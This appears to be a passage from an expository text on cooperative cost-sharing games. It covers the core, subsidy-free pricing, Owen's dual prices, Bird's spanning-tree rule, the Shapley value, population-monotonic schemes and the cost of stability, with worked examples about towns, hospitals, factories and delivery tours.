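A game can have a core without being subadditive. Suppose that each of three players costs 1 alone, c({1, 2}) = 5, c({1, 3}) = c({2, 3}) = 2 and c(N) = 3. Merging players 1 and 2 raises their total cost from 2 to 5, yet shares of 1 each are in the core, because they add up to 3 and no player or pair pays more than its own cost. The high cost of {1, 2} only makes leaving less attractive to that pair.

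The core conditions compare each coalition's cost with what its members pay in the grand coalition, not with the costs of other small coalitions. A core can exist only if c(N) is no higher than the total cost of any split, since the groups in the split would otherwise pay less together by leaving. If this holds, an analyst can replace the game with its subadditive cover without changing the core. Stable shares charge each part of S at most its stand-alone cost, so they charge S no more than the cost of its cheapest division. In this example, the cover lowers c({1, 2}) from 5 to 2 and changes no other cost.

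### Weaker conditions that still settle the question

Concavity is a convenient test for a core, but a small fixed cost can break it. Bando, Hirai and colleagues (2026), in *Cores of 3-distant convex games*, study games of gains in which convexity may fail only between coalitions that differ by swapping one player for another. In terms of costs, the condition is that

c(S ∪ T) + c(S ∩ T) ≤ c(S) + c(T)

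whenever at least three players belong to exactly one of S and T. For such games, provided that c(N) is at most the sum of the players' individual costs, a single inequality decides whether there is a core:

c(N) ≤ [the sum of c(N without i) over all players i]/(n − 1).

The right-hand side is the total for one balanced family, the groups that leave out exactly one player, each with weight 1/(n − 1). The proof modifies the cheapest balanced weights much as Shapley's does, except that it shifts weight from two overlapping groups to their union and intersection. After these shifts, only the grand coalition and the groups missing one player need any weight.

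Bando and colleagues' motivating example is a fixed communication cost for every coalition of two or more players. If we add such a cost of 15 to example A, any two towns pay 3 more together than separately, so the game is not subadditive. All three towns together pay 36, which is still 9 less than they would pay separately. The three pairs cost 32, 33 and 34. Half their total is 49.5, which is more than 36, so the core is non-empty. A split of 12 each is stable. Bando and colleagues also apply the theorem to oligopolies with merger synergies and to producers who combine inputs such as iron ore and coal.

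Du and colleagues start from a planning problem rather than a cost table. Their games concern gains, and coalitions choose among activities, each of which occupies certain players. The total return can be nonlinear, but activities combined cannot return more than the sum of their separate returns. The core is then non-empty exactly when the grand coalition gains as much as it would if returns added up and activities could run part-time.

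The hospitals' savings, 5 million for a pair and 6 million for all three, fit this description. The hospitals can carry out only one of these plans, so they save at most 6 million. In the simplified problem, each pair shares a machine half the time and the total saving is 7.5 million. This is more than 6 million, so the core is empty.

When returns are nonlinear, the core can be empty even if the simplified problem has a whole-number solution. Du and colleagues give an example that we can read as two firms each considering an advertising campaign. One campaign returns 1, but two cancel out and return nothing, so together the firms run one campaign and gain 1. In the simplified problem they run both and gain 2, which is a whole-number solution but more than they can really gain. The core is empty because each firm could gain 1 alone, and together they have only 1 to share.

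This theorem applies to any game of the stated form, even if merging lowers its gains. Du and colleagues show that a variant of the theorem has the Bondareva–Shapley theorem as a special case.

### Subsidy-free prices

A monopoly that sells several services faces the same problem when it sets prices. In 1975 Gerald Faulhaber proposed a test of whether some customers subsidise others. Prices that cover the firm's total cost are subsidy-free if no group of customers pays more than it would cost to serve that group alone. Baseman (1981), in *Open Entry and Cross-Subsidization in Regulated Markets*, describes this as a cooperative game among the customers. If demand is fixed, the revenues from subsidy-free prices form the core of the cost game.

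The ACCC's *Tests for assessing cross subsidy in Australia* sets out two tests that regulators often use. A service that pays more than its stand-alone cost is a source of cross-subsidy, and a service that pays less than its incremental cost, the amount it adds to the total, is a recipient. When revenue equals total cost, the tests are equivalent, because the customers outside S pay at most their stand-alone cost exactly when S pays at least its incremental cost, c(N) − c(N without S). The electricity and fibre cables cost 13 and 12 separately and 15 in one trench, so the electricity customers must pay between 3 and 13, and the fibre customers pay the rest.

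With more services, the tests must cover groups as well as single services. Suppose services 1 and 2 share one duct, services 3 and 4 share another, and each duct costs 5. If the four services pay 4, 4, 1 and 1, each pays less than its stand-alone cost of 5 and more than its incremental cost of 0. But services 1 and 2 together pay 8 for a duct that costs 5. Faulhaber (2005), in *Cross-Subsidy Analysis with More Than Two Services*, notes that people have often misunderstood and misapplied these tests.

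Some natural monopolies have no subsidy-free prices. Take Joskow's cost function C(q) = 1 + q² and five customers who need a quarter of a unit each. One firm can serve all five for 2.5625, or 0.5125 per customer. Any split costs more, because total output is below √2. However, a firm could serve just four of the customers for 2, or 0.5 each. The five groups of four form a balanced family with weights of ¼ and a total of 2.5, which is less than 2.5625, so the core is empty. A new firm could win over any four customers with a price between 0.5 and 0.5125. The fifth would then cost 1.0625 to serve alone, and the industry's total cost would rise to 3.0625.

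The firm can keep everyone together if average cost never rises as output grows to the total, Q. It can charge everyone the average cost, C(Q)/Q per unit, and no group could do better alone, because a smaller output costs at least as much per unit. In the five-customer example, average cost has already started to rise by the time output reaches Q.

According to Grawe's *Intra-Firm Subsidization and Regulation* (1983), Faulhaber showed in 1975 that a natural monopoly with several products may need protection from entry that would reduce welfare. According to Baseman, John Panzar and Robert Willig showed in 1977 that a monopoly with a subadditive cost function may not survive free entry.

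Protection can also shelter a monopoly that should not exist. In an example by Baseman, two services cost 40 each when separate firms provide them, or 80 in total. A single firm that provides both spends 50 on shared inputs and 20 on each service, a total of 90. The firm has a legal monopoly on service 2 but faces competition in service 1. It can charge 35 for service 1, above its incremental cost of 20 and below a rival's cost of 40. It then charges 55 for service 2, whose customers have no other supplier and pay 15 more than they would to a separate firm.

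A regulator who sees only this firm's technology would think each service costs 70 on its own. By those figures, joint production saves 50, the firm is a natural monopoly, and a price of 55 is subsidy-free. At the true least costs, producing the services separately saves 10.

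## Setting cost shares that no group would reject

A monopoly that wants subsidy-free prices, or any group splitting a joint bill, has to calculate specific cost shares. The maximisation behind the Bondareva–Shapley theorem would produce them, but it requires every coalition's stand-alone cost, and with 20 players that means solving about a million planning problems. Quicker methods exist when costs come from a linear program or a spanning tree, or when the game is concave.

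### Pricing each need

Suppose that players can buy fractions of a unit, and that c(S) is the lowest cost p·x of a purchase x that covers the needs of S, so that Ax ≥ b(S). *On the core of linear production games* (Owen, 1975) shows how to find stable shares in the corresponding games where players divide gains. For costs, the method has three steps.

1. Write the dual program for the grand coalition: maximise y·b(N) subject to yA ≤ p and y ≥ 0.
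2. Solve it. The solution y contains a price per unit for each need.
3. Charge each player for its own needs at these prices.

The condition yA ≤ p means that, at these prices, the needs covered by one unit of an option are never worth more than the option costs.

For example, three factories buy electricity. A unit of power costs 4 by day and 5 at night, and a combined contract for one unit of each costs 6. Together the factories need 8 units by day and 7 at night, so they buy 7 combined contracts and 1 daytime unit for 46. The dual prices are 4 by day and 2 at night. One more night unit would add only 2 to the bill, because the factories could replace their single daytime unit with a combined contract.

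| Factory | Day units | Night units | Stand-alone cost | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 22 | 5 × 4 + 1 × 2 = 22 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 21 | 1 × 4 + 4 × 2 = 12 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 12 | 2 × 4 + 2 × 2 = 12 |

The shares add up to 46 because a linear program and its dual have the same optimal value. To see that no coalition S would leave, take any plan x that serves S:

p·x ≥ (yA)·x = y·(Ax) ≥ y·b(S).

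The first inequality holds because no option covers needs worth more than its price, and the second because the plan covers everything S needs. Any plan for S therefore costs at least as much as the members of S pay. This argument, called weak duality, applies to every coalition because the condition yA ≤ p does not depend on S. Yu, Araldo and colleagues (2026), in *From Individual to Shared Ownership*, use the method to divide the gains from a solar plant among three data-centre operators without calculating what any smaller group could gain.

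Owen's shares are stable but can be one-sided. Factories 1 and 2 save 9 by buying together, and factory 2 gets all of it. The core contains every division of that 9, so factory 1 could pay anything from 13 to 22. Martínez Mori and Toriello (2025) recount in *Linear Production Games with Non-transferable Utilities* that Owen knew the method does not find every core division. They also cite a proof that testing whether a proposed division is in the core is co-NP-complete, which means no known method is fast in every case.

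Competition can remove the cost divisions that Owen's method misses. According to *On the Core and Dual Set of Linear Programming Games*, the core shrinks towards the dual shares as identical copies of every player join. A copy of factory 1 can save at most 6 when there are two copies of each factory, at most 3 when there are three, and nothing when there are four. Copies of factory 1 compete for partners because they have more spare daytime demand than the other factories can match.

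Sometimes the dual gives the whole core. *LP-Duality Theory and the Cores of Games* (2023) describes this for the assignment game, in which each buyer trades with at most one seller. Du and colleagues prove it for every game in their nonlinear class with a nonempty core.

### When purchases must be whole numbers

Weak duality still holds if players must buy whole units, because every whole-number plan is also allowed when fractions are. But Owen's proof also needs the prices to cover the full cost, and they may not when units must be whole. In example B, the dual price of 2.5 million per hospital leaves the bill 1.5 million short. Mathematicians call this shortfall the integrality gap. Subadditivity doesn't depend on these prices, so a game can be subadditive and still have no core.

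A gap can also come from a poorly chosen program. Suppose two hospitals can buy only a machine that costs 6 and has room for three. Under a program that counts only capacity, they can buy two thirds of a machine for 4, even though shares of 3 each are stable. Goemans and Skutella (2000), in *Cooperative Facility Location Games*, add the condition that no customer can use a larger fraction of a facility than is open. Each hospital then needs a whole machine, and the gap disappears. They prove that, with such conditions, a facility game has a core exactly when there is no gap. *Algorithmic Aspects of the Core of Combinatorial Optimization Games* gives a similar test for several games on networks.

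In one of Goemans and Skutella's examples, three customers live along a road with a possible site between each pair of neighbours. Opening a site costs 1, and so does connecting a customer to a site next to it. The cheapest plan opens both sites and costs 5. The only stable shares are 2, 1 and 2, which are also the dual solution. The outer customers each pay for a site and their own connection, while the middle one pays only for its connection. If the middle customer had to pay more than 1, it could join either neighbour and serve them both from one site for a total of 3.

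### Charging each village for its first link

Villages that build a network also cannot buy part of a link, but their game always has a nonempty core. Under the rule Bird proposed in 1976, each village pays for the first link on its path to the source. Borm and colleagues describe how to find the shares while building the network.

1. Start from the source.
2. Find the cheapest link from the network to a village outside it. Build that link and charge its cost to the village.
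3. Repeat until the network includes every village.

In their three-village example, villages 1 and 3 have the cheapest links to the source, at 10 each. If the builders start with village 1, they add village 2 for 6 and then village 3 for 5, so the shares for villages 1, 2 and 3 are 10, 6 and 5. If they start with village 3, the shares are 6, 5 and 10. Both networks cost 21.

| Coalition | Stand-alone cost | Pays under 10, 6, 5 | Pays under 6, 5, 10 |
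| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| {1} | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| {2} | 12 | 6 | 5 |
| {3} | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| {1, 2} | 16 | 16 | 11 |
| {1, 3} | 18 | 15 | 16 |
| {2, 3} | 15 | 11 | 15 |

To prove that Bird's shares are always stable, take the cheapest network for a coalition S and add the links that the villages outside S pay for. Every outside village can now follow these links until it reaches the source or a member of S, which already has a connection. The enlarged network therefore serves everyone, so it costs at least c(N):

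c(S) + (what the others pay) ≥ c(N) = (what S pays) + (what the others pay).

It follows that S pays at most c(S).

Village 1 pays 10 or 6 depending on which of two equally cheap networks the builders choose. Averaging the two sets of shares gives 8, 5.5 and 7.5, which do not depend on that arbitrary choice. These shares are also stable, because any average of stable shares is stable.

### Averaging over joining orders

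In a concave game, if players join one at a time and each pays what it adds to the cost, the resulting shares are stable whatever the order. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, is the average of these payments over all possible orders. In example A, whichever town joins first pays for the plant.

| Joining order | Town 1 | Town 2 | Town 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 2, 3 or 1, 3, 2 | 14 | 3 | 4 |
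| 2, 1, 3 or 2, 3, 1 | 2 | 15 | 4 |
| 3, 1, 2 or 3, 2, 1 | 2 | 3 | 16 |
| Average | 6 | 7 | 8 |

With n players, player i's share is

∑ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)!/n!] × [c(S ∪ {i}) − c(S)],

where the sum runs over every coalition S without i, including the empty one, and |S| is the size of S. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the members of S join before i when the order is random. The shares are stable in a concave game because they are an average of stable shares.

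In some games the Shapley value can be calculated without such a sum. Borm and colleagues show that, for the homes that share roads to a community centre, the Shapley value divides the cost of each road equally among the homes that use it. Home 4 pays a quarter of the 12 for the first road, half of the 6 for the next and all of the 3 for the last, a total of 9. The other homes pay 3, 8 and 6.

Example A has many other stable divisions. Any two towns can serve themselves for 12 plus the cost of their pipes, so the third must pay at least the cost of its own pipe. Conversely, if each town pays for its own pipe and the towns split the 12 for the plant in any way, no coalition pays more than its stand-alone cost. For example, Town 1 could pay for the whole plant, as it does when it joins first. It would then save nothing, and the others would save 12 each.

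Stability therefore doesn't make a division fair, and a group that wants a fair one needs another standard. The Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions:

- The shares add up to the total cost.
- Two players who always add the same amount pay the same.
- A player who adds only its stand-alone cost to every coalition pays that cost.
- When a game is the sum of two others, so are its shares.

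These conditions use only the cost table, which doesn't record how much sewage each town produces. A large town and a small one pay equally for the plant.

The Shapley value may not be stable when a cost game is not concave. In *Sharing the Gains of Aggregation*, Eriksen and Kazempour (2026) study consumers who pool the differences between the electricity they ordered and the amount they used. When the power system is short, a group pays a penalty for each unit of its own shortage and nothing if it has a surplus. Pooling cannot raise the total penalty, because one member's surplus can cancel another's shortage.

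Their counterexample to concavity has three consumers. Consumer 1 is 2 units short, and consumers 2 and 3 have surpluses of 3 and 1. If the penalty is 1 per unit of shortage, the Shapley shares are 5/6, −4/6 and −1/6. Consumers 1 and 2 together pay 1/6, but on their own they would pay nothing because consumer 2's surplus covers consumer 1's shortage, so these shares are unstable. Charging everyone nothing is stable. Owen's method does this because the group has a surplus overall, so one more unit of demand would cost nothing.

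With data from 19 Danish consumers in 2024, the Shapley value and five other rules from game theory all gave stable shares. A flat rate per unit of electricity charged some consumers more than twice their stand-alone cost.

### When another player joins

A merger that lowers total cost can still raise an existing member's share. Suppose a fourth factory joins the electricity group and needs 4 units at night and none by day. Its stand-alone cost is 20, but its joining raises the joint bill by only 17, from 46 to 63. Night power is now scarcer, so Owen's prices change to 1 by day and 5 at night. Factory 2's share rises from 12 to 21, and factory 1's falls from 22 to 10. The old and new divisions are each stable for their own group, but factory 2 has reason to oppose the newcomer.

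*Population monotonic allocation schemes for cooperative games with transferable utility* (Sprumont, 1990) defines a population monotonic allocation scheme, which sets cost shares for every coalition, not just the grand coalition. The shares for a coalition S add up to c(S), and no player's share rises when a coalition grows. The members of S therefore pay at most c(S) in total in any larger coalition, so they would not pay less by leaving it. Such a scheme can exist only if every subgame has a nonempty core.

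Concave games always have such a scheme. Sonmez (2014) reports in *Population-Monotonicity of the Nucleolus on a Class of Public Good Problems* that Sprumont showed the Shapley value provides one. When new players join, a member can only have more players ahead of it in a random order, so by concavity it adds no more to the cost than before. Sonmez shows that the nucleolus lacks this property. The nucleolus makes the smallest saving of any coalition as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on.

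Firms that order stock together can share costs by an even simpler rule. *Cost allocations in interval inventory situations* (Gonçalves-Dosantos, Meca and Ozcan, 2025) describes a game in which each order has a fixed cost a, whatever its size. If firm i would place mᵢ orders a year on its own, a coalition's yearly cost for ordering and storage is 2a√(∑mᵢ²). The rule charges each firm in proportion to mᵢ².

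Suppose an order costs 50 and two firms would place 3 and 4 orders a year on their own. Separately they would pay 300 and 400. Together they pay 500, which the rule splits into 180 and 320. If a third firm that would place 12 orders a year joins them, the total rises to 1,300, but the first two firms' shares fall to about 69 and 123. Firm i's share is 2amᵢ²/√(∑mⱼ²), where a is the cost of an order and mᵢ is the number of orders the firm would place alone each year, so a new member lowers every existing share by increasing the denominator.

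Concavity is sufficient but not necessary for a population monotonic allocation scheme to exist. *Minimum cost spanning tree games and population monotonic allocation schemes* (2004) gives an algorithm that finds such a scheme for every spanning-tree game. Bird's rule does not always provide one. In the three-village example, village 2 pays 5 when it builds a network with village 3, but 6 if village 1 then joins and the builders choose the network that starts from village 1.

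Some games have no such scheme even though every subgame has a nonempty core. Suppose firms 1 and 2 each have a load to send north, and firms 3 and 4 each have one to send south. A round trip costs 1 and can carry one load each way. The total cost for all four firms is 2, and paying ½ each is stable.

Suppose only firms 1 and 3 share a trip. If firm 2 joins them, the total is 2, but firm 3 could pair with either northbound firm for 1, so the only stable shares are 1 for each northbound firm and 0 for firm 3. If firm 4 joins instead, firm 3 must pay 1 and firm 1 pays 0. Firms 1 and 3 would each have to pay 1 from the start to ensure that neither newcomer could raise a share, but their trip costs only 1 in total.

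This is a cost version of an assignment game. *Population Lorenz-monotonic allocation schemes for TU-games* (2024) reports that Sprumont proved no scheme exists in an assignment game with at least two buyers and two sellers if every pair gains from trading.

Norde and Reijnierse (2000), in *A Dual Description of the Class of Games*, give an exact test. With four players it has 60 inequalities, of which 36 guarantee a core in every subgame. The other 24 include

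c({1, 2, 3}) + c({2, 3, 4}) ≤ c({1, 2}) + c({2, 3}) + c({3, 4}).

Each player appears equally often on both sides of the inequality, but in larger groups on the left. If no player's share rises as their group grows, the total cost on the left cannot exceed the total on the right. The transport firms fail a version of this test that takes them in the order 1, 3, 2, 4, because the left side is 4 and the right side is 3.

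A group that expects to grow also needs a rule it can write into its founding agreement before it knows who will join. Blier-Wong and Lauzier (2026) look for such rules for organisations that pool risks, such as insurers and governments, in *Designing entry-monotone risk-sharing pools*. If the members are risk averse, every coalition has a core, but the Shapley value, the nucleolus and most other rules can still make existing members worse off when someone joins. One rule they propose gives each member savings in proportion to the risk it contributes, and they identify conditions under which no member loses when the pool grows.

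*Incentives for Early Arrival in Cost Sharing* (2024) considers players who arrive one at a time and requires that no share rise as more arrive. This requirement is easier to meet because only the groups that form need shares. Charging each newcomer the cost it adds would meet it, since earlier shares would never change. But in example A the first town would pay for the plant and the others only for their pipes, so each town would want another to go first.

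### Bargaining as one

Players can also merge and bargain as a single party without changing any real cost. Suppose that towns 1 and 2 in example A form a joint utility and negotiate with town 3. The stand-alone costs are 17 for the utility and 16 for town 3, and the total is still 21. With two parties, the Shapley value splits the plant's cost in half instead of in thirds. The utility pays 11, although its towns would have paid a total of 13 separately, and town 3's share rises from 8 to 10.

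A rule is merging-proof if players never gain by merging into one, and splitting-proof if a player never gains by dividing into several. In *Merging and splitting in cooperative games*, Knudsen and Østerdal (2005) show that, for games of gains, no rule that ignores the players' names can have both properties, even if the games are convex.

Suppose a rule had both properties, so that merging and splitting never changed what a group receives. In their example, players 1 and 2 earn 1 each alone and 4 together. Player 3 earns 2 alone and 3 with either of them, and all three earn 6. If players 1 and 2 merge, the merged party earns 4 alone and player 3 earns 2. The same game arises if three identical players earn 2 alone, 4 as a pair and 6 all together, and two of them merge. Identical players receive equal shares, so the merged party must receive two thirds of the total, which is 4. Players 1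 and 2 split this equally, so player 1 gets 2.

If players 2 and 3 merge instead, player 1 faces a party that earns 3 on its own. The same game arises when three of four identical players merge, if one player earns 1, a pair earns 2, a trio earns 3 and all four earn 6. Because the four are identical, player 1 must receive a quarter of the total, or 1.5, which contradicts the first result.

Requiring stability makes the conflict worse. Knudsen and Østerdal prove that a rule that ignores names and always gives a core division can be neither merging-proof nor splitting-proof across all games that have a core. Their example for merging matches the savings of firms 1, 2 and 3 in the transport game. The firms save 1 in total, and in the core firm 3 gets all of it because the northbound firms compete for its load. If firms 1 and 2 merge, the merged firm and firm 3 can save only by cooperating, so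 a rule that ignores names must give each of them ½. Firms 1 and 2 therefore gain ½ by merging.

In convex games, the most equal core division of the gains is merging-proof, meaning that players cannot gain by merging. In example A, this rule saves each town 8. If towns 1 and 2 merged, their joint utility would get 12 of the total saving of 24, which is no more than it could save on its own. It would pay 17, whereas the two towns would pay 13 in total if they stayed separate. However, a utility that already serves both towns could cut its share by splitting in two.

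These impossibility results apply to rules that use only the table of costs or gains. Owen's method also uses the players' needs. Merging doesn't change a group's total needs, so the prices stay the same and a merged player pays exactly what its parts would have paid. In the transport game, the two northbound firms pay 2 whether or not they merge. A player could still lower its bill by understating its needs, so someone else has to measure them. In Eriksen and Kazempour's model, the supplier forecasts every consumer's demand, and no consumer can gain by misreporting.

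## What to do when no stable division exists

No rule can produce stable shares when the core is empty. The hospitals' advanced machine costs 9 million, and they will pay at most 7.5 million between them. Someone outside the group can pay the missing 1.5 million, or the hospitals can accept shares that give some pair a reason to leave. They can also ignore threats that nobody is likely to carry out, or give up the joint machine.

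### Paying the group to stay

In Bachrach and colleagues' version of the story, the mayor contributes 3 million to the advanced machine and asks each hospital for 2 million. Any two hospitals then pay 4 million together, so they have no reason to buy a standard machine for 5 million. A contribution of 1.5 million would have been enough, because each hospital would then pay 2.5 million and any two would pay exactly 5 million.

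A game's cost of stability is the smallest subsidy that makes some set of shares stable. It equals c(N) minus the largest total that one can charge without giving any coalition a reason to leave. The maximisation behind the Bondareva–Shapley theorem finds that total.

The subsidy must depend on all three hospitals buying together. It costs the mayor 1.5 million but reduces total spending by only 1 million, from 10 million if the hospitals split to 9 million if they buy together. The hospitals pay 2.5 million less than they would after a split. The offer therefore makes sense for a mayor who cares about total spending on X-ray machines, but not for one who cares only about the city's budget.

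### Tolerating a small grievance

If each hospital pays 3 million, every pair pays 6 million and could save 1 million by leaving. If leaving would cost the pair more than that in legal fees and delay, the equal shares will hold. No other division of the 9 million reduces the most that a pair could save by leaving. Each hospital belongs to two pairs, so the three pairs' payments always add up to 18 million. Their stand-alone costs add up to 15 million, so some pair must overpay by at least 1 million.

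The least core is the set of divisions that minimize the largest overpayment by any coalition. One can also measure the overpayment per member or as a percentage of the coalition's stand-alone cost.

| Measure | Hospitals |
| --- | --- |
| Smallest subsidy | 1.5 million |
| Largest share of the cost that stable shares recover | 7.5/9, or 83% |
| Smallest tolerated overpayment per coalition | 1 million |
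| Smallest tolerated overpayment per member | 0.5 million |
| Smallest tolerated overpayment as a percentage | 20% |

With n players, the smallest subsidy that makes a division stable is n times the smallest overpayment per member that must be tolerated without a subsidy. Suppose the shares cover the whole cost and no coalition overpays by more than ε per member. If we cut every share by ε, the shares become stable and a subsidy of nε covers the shortfall. Conversely, if a subsidy D makes some shares stable, we can withdraw it and add D/n to each share. The shares then cover the whole cost, and no coalition overpays by more than D/n per member.

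Zou and colleagues show that the percentage contains the same information. If stable shares recover 7.5 million, raising each share by 20% recovers 9 million, and no coalition pays more than 120% of its stand-alone cost.

The overpayment per coalition, by contrast, does not grow with the size of the coalition, so it is the right measure when leaving has a single fixed cost, such as one contract penalty. In a subadditive game, the subsidy is at least n/(n − 1) times and at most √n times the smallest tolerated overpayment per coalition. Bachrach and colleagues prove these limits for games of gains. The limits also apply to cost games, because a cost game and its savings game need the same subsidy and have the same overpayments. With 25 players, an authority that can fine any group for leaving would therefore need a fine of between one fifth and 96% of the subsidy, and it would never have to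 collect it.

### Letting the group split

The hospitals can split into a pair and a single buyer for a total of 10 million, but the hospital left out can break up the pair by offering one of its members a better deal. In every subadditive game with an empty core, some coalition can likewise gain by leaving any division into separate groups that each pay their own cost. If no coalition could gain, the groups' total cost would be at least c(N), by subadditivity, and at most c(N), because otherwise the grand coalition would gain by forming. The total would then equal c(N), so the players' shares would be in the core, which is empty.

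A subsidy could keep the split stable, but it would have to be 2.5 million, since the hospitals would still pay at most 7.5 million. Splitting is a remedy only when the game is not subadditive and separate groups cost less in total than one large group.

The hospitals may still not all join together. Once two of them have paid for a standard machine, neither can recover its money by joining hospital 3, so the bargaining stops after 10 million has been spent.

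### Ignoring some threats

The definition of stability assumes that every coalition can leave, but some coalitions may be unable to organise. Suppose that hospitals 1 and 3 have no contact except through hospital 2. The pair {1, 3} then cannot threaten to leave, and shares of 4, 1 and 4 million cover the whole cost. Hospital 2 pays less because each of the others needs it as a partner.

Meir, Zick and colleagues (2013), in *Bounding the Cost of Stability in Games over Interaction Networks*, study games in which players share gains and only groups connected by a communication network can leave. If the network has no loops, no subsidy is needed. Otherwise, the total payment needed to keep everyone from leaving is at most k + 1 times the total gain, where k is the network's treewidth, a measure of how far it is from being a tree. A single loop has a treewidth of 2.

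A contract can also remove threats to break away. If hospitals 1 and 2 bind themselves to act as one, only two parties remain, and subadditivity guarantees a stable division between them. The pair could pay 4.5 million together and hospital 3 the same. However, hospital 3 would prefer to be in the pair, so the hospitals would compete over who joins it before the contract is signed.

### How much stable shares can recover

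Stable shares can always recover at least

1/(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

of the total cost if the game is subadditive and monotone. The following procedure finds such shares.

1. Find the coalition with the lowest cost per member not yet charged.
2. Charge each of those members that amount.
3. Repeat until every player has a charge.
4. Divide all the charges by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n.

Before the division, the charges add up to the total cost of the coalitions chosen in step 1. Together these coalitions include everyone, though some may overlap. In a monotone subadditive game, the subadditive inequality also holds for overlapping groups, so the charges add up to at least c(N).

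Let S be any coalition with k members. When the procedure charges the first of them, S is available at c(S)/k per member, so the charge is at most c(S)/k. When it charges the second, at least k − 1 members of S have not yet been charged, so the charge is at most c(S)/(k − 1). This continues to the last member, who is charged at most c(S). The charges to S therefore total at most c(S) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k). After the division, the total is at most c(S), so the shares are stable.

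For the hospitals, the procedure first chooses a pair and charges its members 2.5 million each, then charges the remaining hospital 5 million. Dividing these charges by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 gives shares of about 1.36, 1.36 and 2.73 million, which recover 5.45 million in total. This is more than the guaranteed 4.9 million (55% of 9 million) but less than the 7.5 million that the best stable shares recover.

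| Players | Guaranteed share of the cost |
| --- | --- |
| 3 | 55% |
| 10 | 34% |
| 100 | 19% |
| 1,000 | 13% |

Bachrach and colleagues derive the bound from set-covering games. Every monotone subadditive cost game is a set-covering game, because one can treat each coalition S as a package that serves its members at cost c(S).

No general guarantee can be much better. Suppose 1,023 customers each have a different string of ten binary digits, excluding the string of all zeros, and so do 1,023 packages that cost 1 each. A package serves a customer if the number of positions where both their strings have a 1 is odd. Each package serves 512 customers, and serving everyone takes ten packages. Each customer is also served by 512 packages, so stable shares add up to at most 1,023/512, or just under 2. They therefore recover at most 20% of the cost, compared with a guarantee of 13%. With two binary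 digits, the same construction gives three customers and three packages that each serve a pair, much like the hospitals.

The guarantee is far better when players are interchangeable, so that cost depends only on the size of the group. The best stable shares then charge each player the lowest average cost of any group size. In a monotone subadditive game, these shares recover at least n/(2(n − 1)) of the total cost, which is always more than half. The worst case is a machine that costs 1 and can serve up to n − 1 players, so serving all n requires two machines. In the earlier example of five customers and a firm with the cost function 1 + q², charging each customer 0.5 recovers 2.5 of the 2.5625 total, or about 98%.

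### Bounds for games of gains

In a superadditive game of gains with n players, the smallest total payment that keeps everyone together can be as much as √n times what the players earn together, v(N), but never more. For such a game, it is enough to check balanced families in which every two coalitions overlap. No coalition earns more than v(N), so the payment is at most v(N) times the sum of the weights. If some coalition T in the family has at most √n members, the sum of the weights is at most √n, because every coalition contains a member of T and the weights of the coalitions containing any given member add up to 1. If every coalition has more than √n members, the sum is below √n, because the weights multiplied by the coalitions' sizes add up to n.

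The worst case comes close to this limit. Suppose seven players form seven teams of three, every two teams share exactly one player, and any group containing a whole team earns 1. Two groups with no players in common can never both earn 1, so the game is superadditive. Each player is on three teams, and every team must receive at least 1, so the players must receive at least 7/3 in total, although they earn only 1. The same kind of arrangement with 993 players and teams of 32 requires paying the players about 31 times what they earn.

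For 1,000 players, the √n bound is about 32, while in a monotone subadditive cost game the total cost is at most about 7.5 times what stable shares recover. A cost game and its savings game need the same subsidy, but neither bound can be converted into the other because the first is relative to savings and the second to cost. Bachrach and colleagues give an example with three players in which every pair costs 10 and all three cost 17. Stable shares recover at most 15, so the subsidy is 2, or about 12% of the cost. If each player alone costs 10, the group saves 13 by cooperating and the subsidy is 15% of the savings. If each player alone costs 7, the group saves only 4 and the subsidy is half the savings.

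### When an extra player lowers the cost

If costs are not monotone, stable shares may recover none of the total cost. Borm and colleagues show this with a Chinese postman game, named after the problem of finding the shortest route along every street of a town. Four streets form a square, and a fifth runs diagonally across it from the post office to the opposite corner. Each street is a player and costs 1 to walk. Every street pays for one walk along itself, and c(S) is the cost of any extra walking the postman must do to serve the group S.

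Two adjacent sides of the square form a closed loop with the diagonal, as do the other two sides with the diagonal, and all four sides without it. Each of these three coalitions of streets therefore has no extra cost. But the postman cannot walk all five streets without repeating one, so c(N) = 1. Each street belongs to two of the three coalitions, so adding up the coalitions' payments counts every street's payment twice. If no coalition pays more than its cost of 0, the total payment is at most 0, and the whole extra cost of 1 has to be covered from outside.

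The game is subadditive because the postman can combine any two routes at the post office. It isn't monotone. Two sides that form a triangle with the diagonal have an extra cost of 1, because the postman must return along the diagonal, but the extra cost falls to 0 when the diagonal joins their group.

The recovery rate depends on which costs are counted. If c(S) were the full cost of the postman's route, the game would be monotone and the total cost would be 6. Stable shares would recover 5 of it, leaving the same subsidy of 1. A low recovery rate may therefore simply mean that the accounts leave out costs the players pay without dispute.

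The result for interchangeable players also needs monotone costs, although Bachrach and colleagues state it for all subadditive games. For example, suppose that in a three-player game, serving any one player costs 10, any two cost 1 and all three cost 11. No merger raises total cost, but no pair will pay more than 1, so stable shares recover at most 1.5 of the 11.

### Delivery tours

Farms that share a delivery vehicle may also have no stable division, even though merging tours never adds distance when the triangle inequality holds. If distances are the same in both directions, a stable division always exists for up to five farms but may not for six. If distances differ by direction, one may not exist even for four.

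Borm and colleagues cite a six-player example by Arie Tamir, in which the full tour costs 8 and three groups of four players could each make their own tour for 5. Every player belongs to two of these groups, so stable shares can add up to at most 7.5.

The same thing can happen with straight-line distances on a map, as Faigle, Fekete and colleagues (1998) show in *On approximately fair cost allocation in Euclidean TSP games*. In an example based on their layout, three straight roads leave the client at equal angles, and each has one farm 2 km out and another 10 km out. The shortest tour of all six farms is about 56.5 km, and a tour of the four farms on any two roads is 37.3 km. The three possible pairs of roads together include each farm twice, so stable shares can cover at most half the combined cost of those three tours, or 56.0 km. Charging each outer farm for 17 km and each inner farm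 for 1.66 km reaches this limit, so a subsidy of less than 1% is enough.

Besson Niebles and colleagues describe how to bound the subsidy for tours in general by using a cheaper game that has a core. If every coalition costs no more in the cheaper game than in the real one, stable shares for the cheaper game are also stable for the real one, so the subsidy is at most the difference between the two games' total costs.

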